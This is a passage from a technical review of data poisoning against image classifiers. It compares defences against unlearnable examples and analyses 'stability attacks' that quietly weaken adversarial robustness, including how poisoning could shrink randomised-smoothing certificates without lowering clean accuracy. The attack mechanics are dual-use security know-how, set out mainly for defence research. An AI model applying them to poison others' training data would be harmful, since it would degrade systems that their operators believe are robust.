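The learned policy beat random operations when the substitute network had trained on the same poison, but usually lost to them when the network had not. Even the gain on the same poison is uncertain. With error-minimising noise, it disappeared on two other architectures. With NTGA, the learned policy could also use greyscale conversion, but random operations may not have had that option, because their figures are identical to those from the comparison without it.

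UEraser's fixed alterations beat the learned policy on all six poisons that Dang and colleagues tested. They report no training times, so their paper does not show whether the gradient search saves computation.

One of their observations is good evidence for choosing the worst copy. When they trained with the learned policy but without selection, clean accuracy stayed near 25%, because many of the sampled alterations left the shortcut intact. If only 20% of alterations break the shortcut, at least one of five draws will break it 67% of the time. An intact shortcut gives a low loss, so the copy with the highest loss tends to be one in which the shortcut is broken. If 90% of alterations break it, which may be closer to the truth for UEraser, selection adds little.

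### Broken shortcuts or smoother boundaries

These defence studies measured accuracy, and in some cases the linear separability of the data or the mutual information between features. None measured input gradients, boundary distance or boundary curvature, so the argument for either explanation has to rest on which defences work.

Several successful defences alter the training data without penalising the network's response to small changes in its input. One is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from the images. In the tests by Zhu, Miao and colleagues, training on compressed poisoned data gave 80% to 84% accuracy, depending on the poison, when averaged over seven compression levels. Compressed clean data gave 84%. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) describes a defence that cleans the images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It gave 84% to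 91% accuracy in the same tests.

Another defence uses adversarial noise computed for a different network. Zhu, Yu and Gao adversarially trained a small two-layer network, used it to add noise to the poisoned images, and then trained a ResNet-18 on the result. The first-order penalty does not apply because the noise does not follow the ResNet's own gradient. The noise alone raised accuracy from 10% to 90% on one poison but did almost nothing against another, error-minimising noise. Combining the defence with strong augmentation raised accuracy on that second poison to 88%, compared with 76% for the augmentation alone.

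Tao and colleagues' experiment with composite images separates the two explanations most clearly. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit always matched the class. A network trained normally relied entirely on the digit, so its accuracy fell to about 49% when the digits were random. Standard adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 per pixel reached at most 52%. When the adversary could change the digit without limit but could not change the photograph, accuracy with random digits rose to between 89% and 91%, depending on the architecture. The network learned to use the photograph's pixels even though this training did not penalize slopes in them.

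Breaking shortcuts therefore explains the recovery of clean accuracy better than smoothing does. Adversarial training may also smooth the boundary, and this might account for part of its effect. Training on poisoned data with an explicit gradient penalty would test that more directly.

### Poison aimed at robustness itself

A network trained on poisoned data can have normal clean accuracy and still be easy to attack. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) call poisoning meant to cause this a stability attack. The attacker strengthens weak but genuine features so that adversarial training no longer teaches the network to ignore them.

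The earlier model with one strong feature and 30,000 weak ones shows how. Suppose the noise now has standard deviation 1/3, and the attacker uses a budget of 0.02 to raise the weak features' averages in the training data from 0.01 to 0.03. A training adversary with the same budget lowers them back to 0.01, where they still help, so adversarial training produces the same classifier as ordinary training on clean data. Its accuracy is almost 100% on clean inputs and about 0.1% under attack. Adversarial training on clean data would have kept 99.8% accuracy under attack. The boundary is flat in both cases, but the one learned from poisoned data relies on features that an attacker can reverse.

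In this model, a training budget of 0.03 restores the robust classifier. More generally, a budget of 2ε is enough to control the risk from attacks of size ε, because every point within ε of the clean image lies within 2ε of the poisoned one. Like the bound on clean risk, this requires the worst-case loss to become small. Tao and colleagues found stability attacks harmful on benchmark datasets, and recommend a training budget of about 1.5ε to 1.75ε in practice. For the usual ε of 8/255, that is 12/255 to 14/255, and the larger budget would probably lower clean accuracy further.

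Certificates from randomised smoothing have the same weakness in principle. The certified radius depends on the winning class's share of the noisy votes. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, poisoning that lowered this share from 99% to 80% would leave the label unchanged but shrink the radius from 1.16 to 0.42. The smaller radius would still be valid for the poisoned network, and a test of clean accuracy would not reveal that it had shrunk.

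A certificate with a large enough radius around a poisoned training image also covers the clean version. But a change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.74, and the MaxUp networks of Gong and colleagues reached a certified radius of 2.0 on only 22% of test images. Certificates like these would rarely extend from a poisoned image to the clean one, and protecting the clean image against further changes would require an even larger radius.
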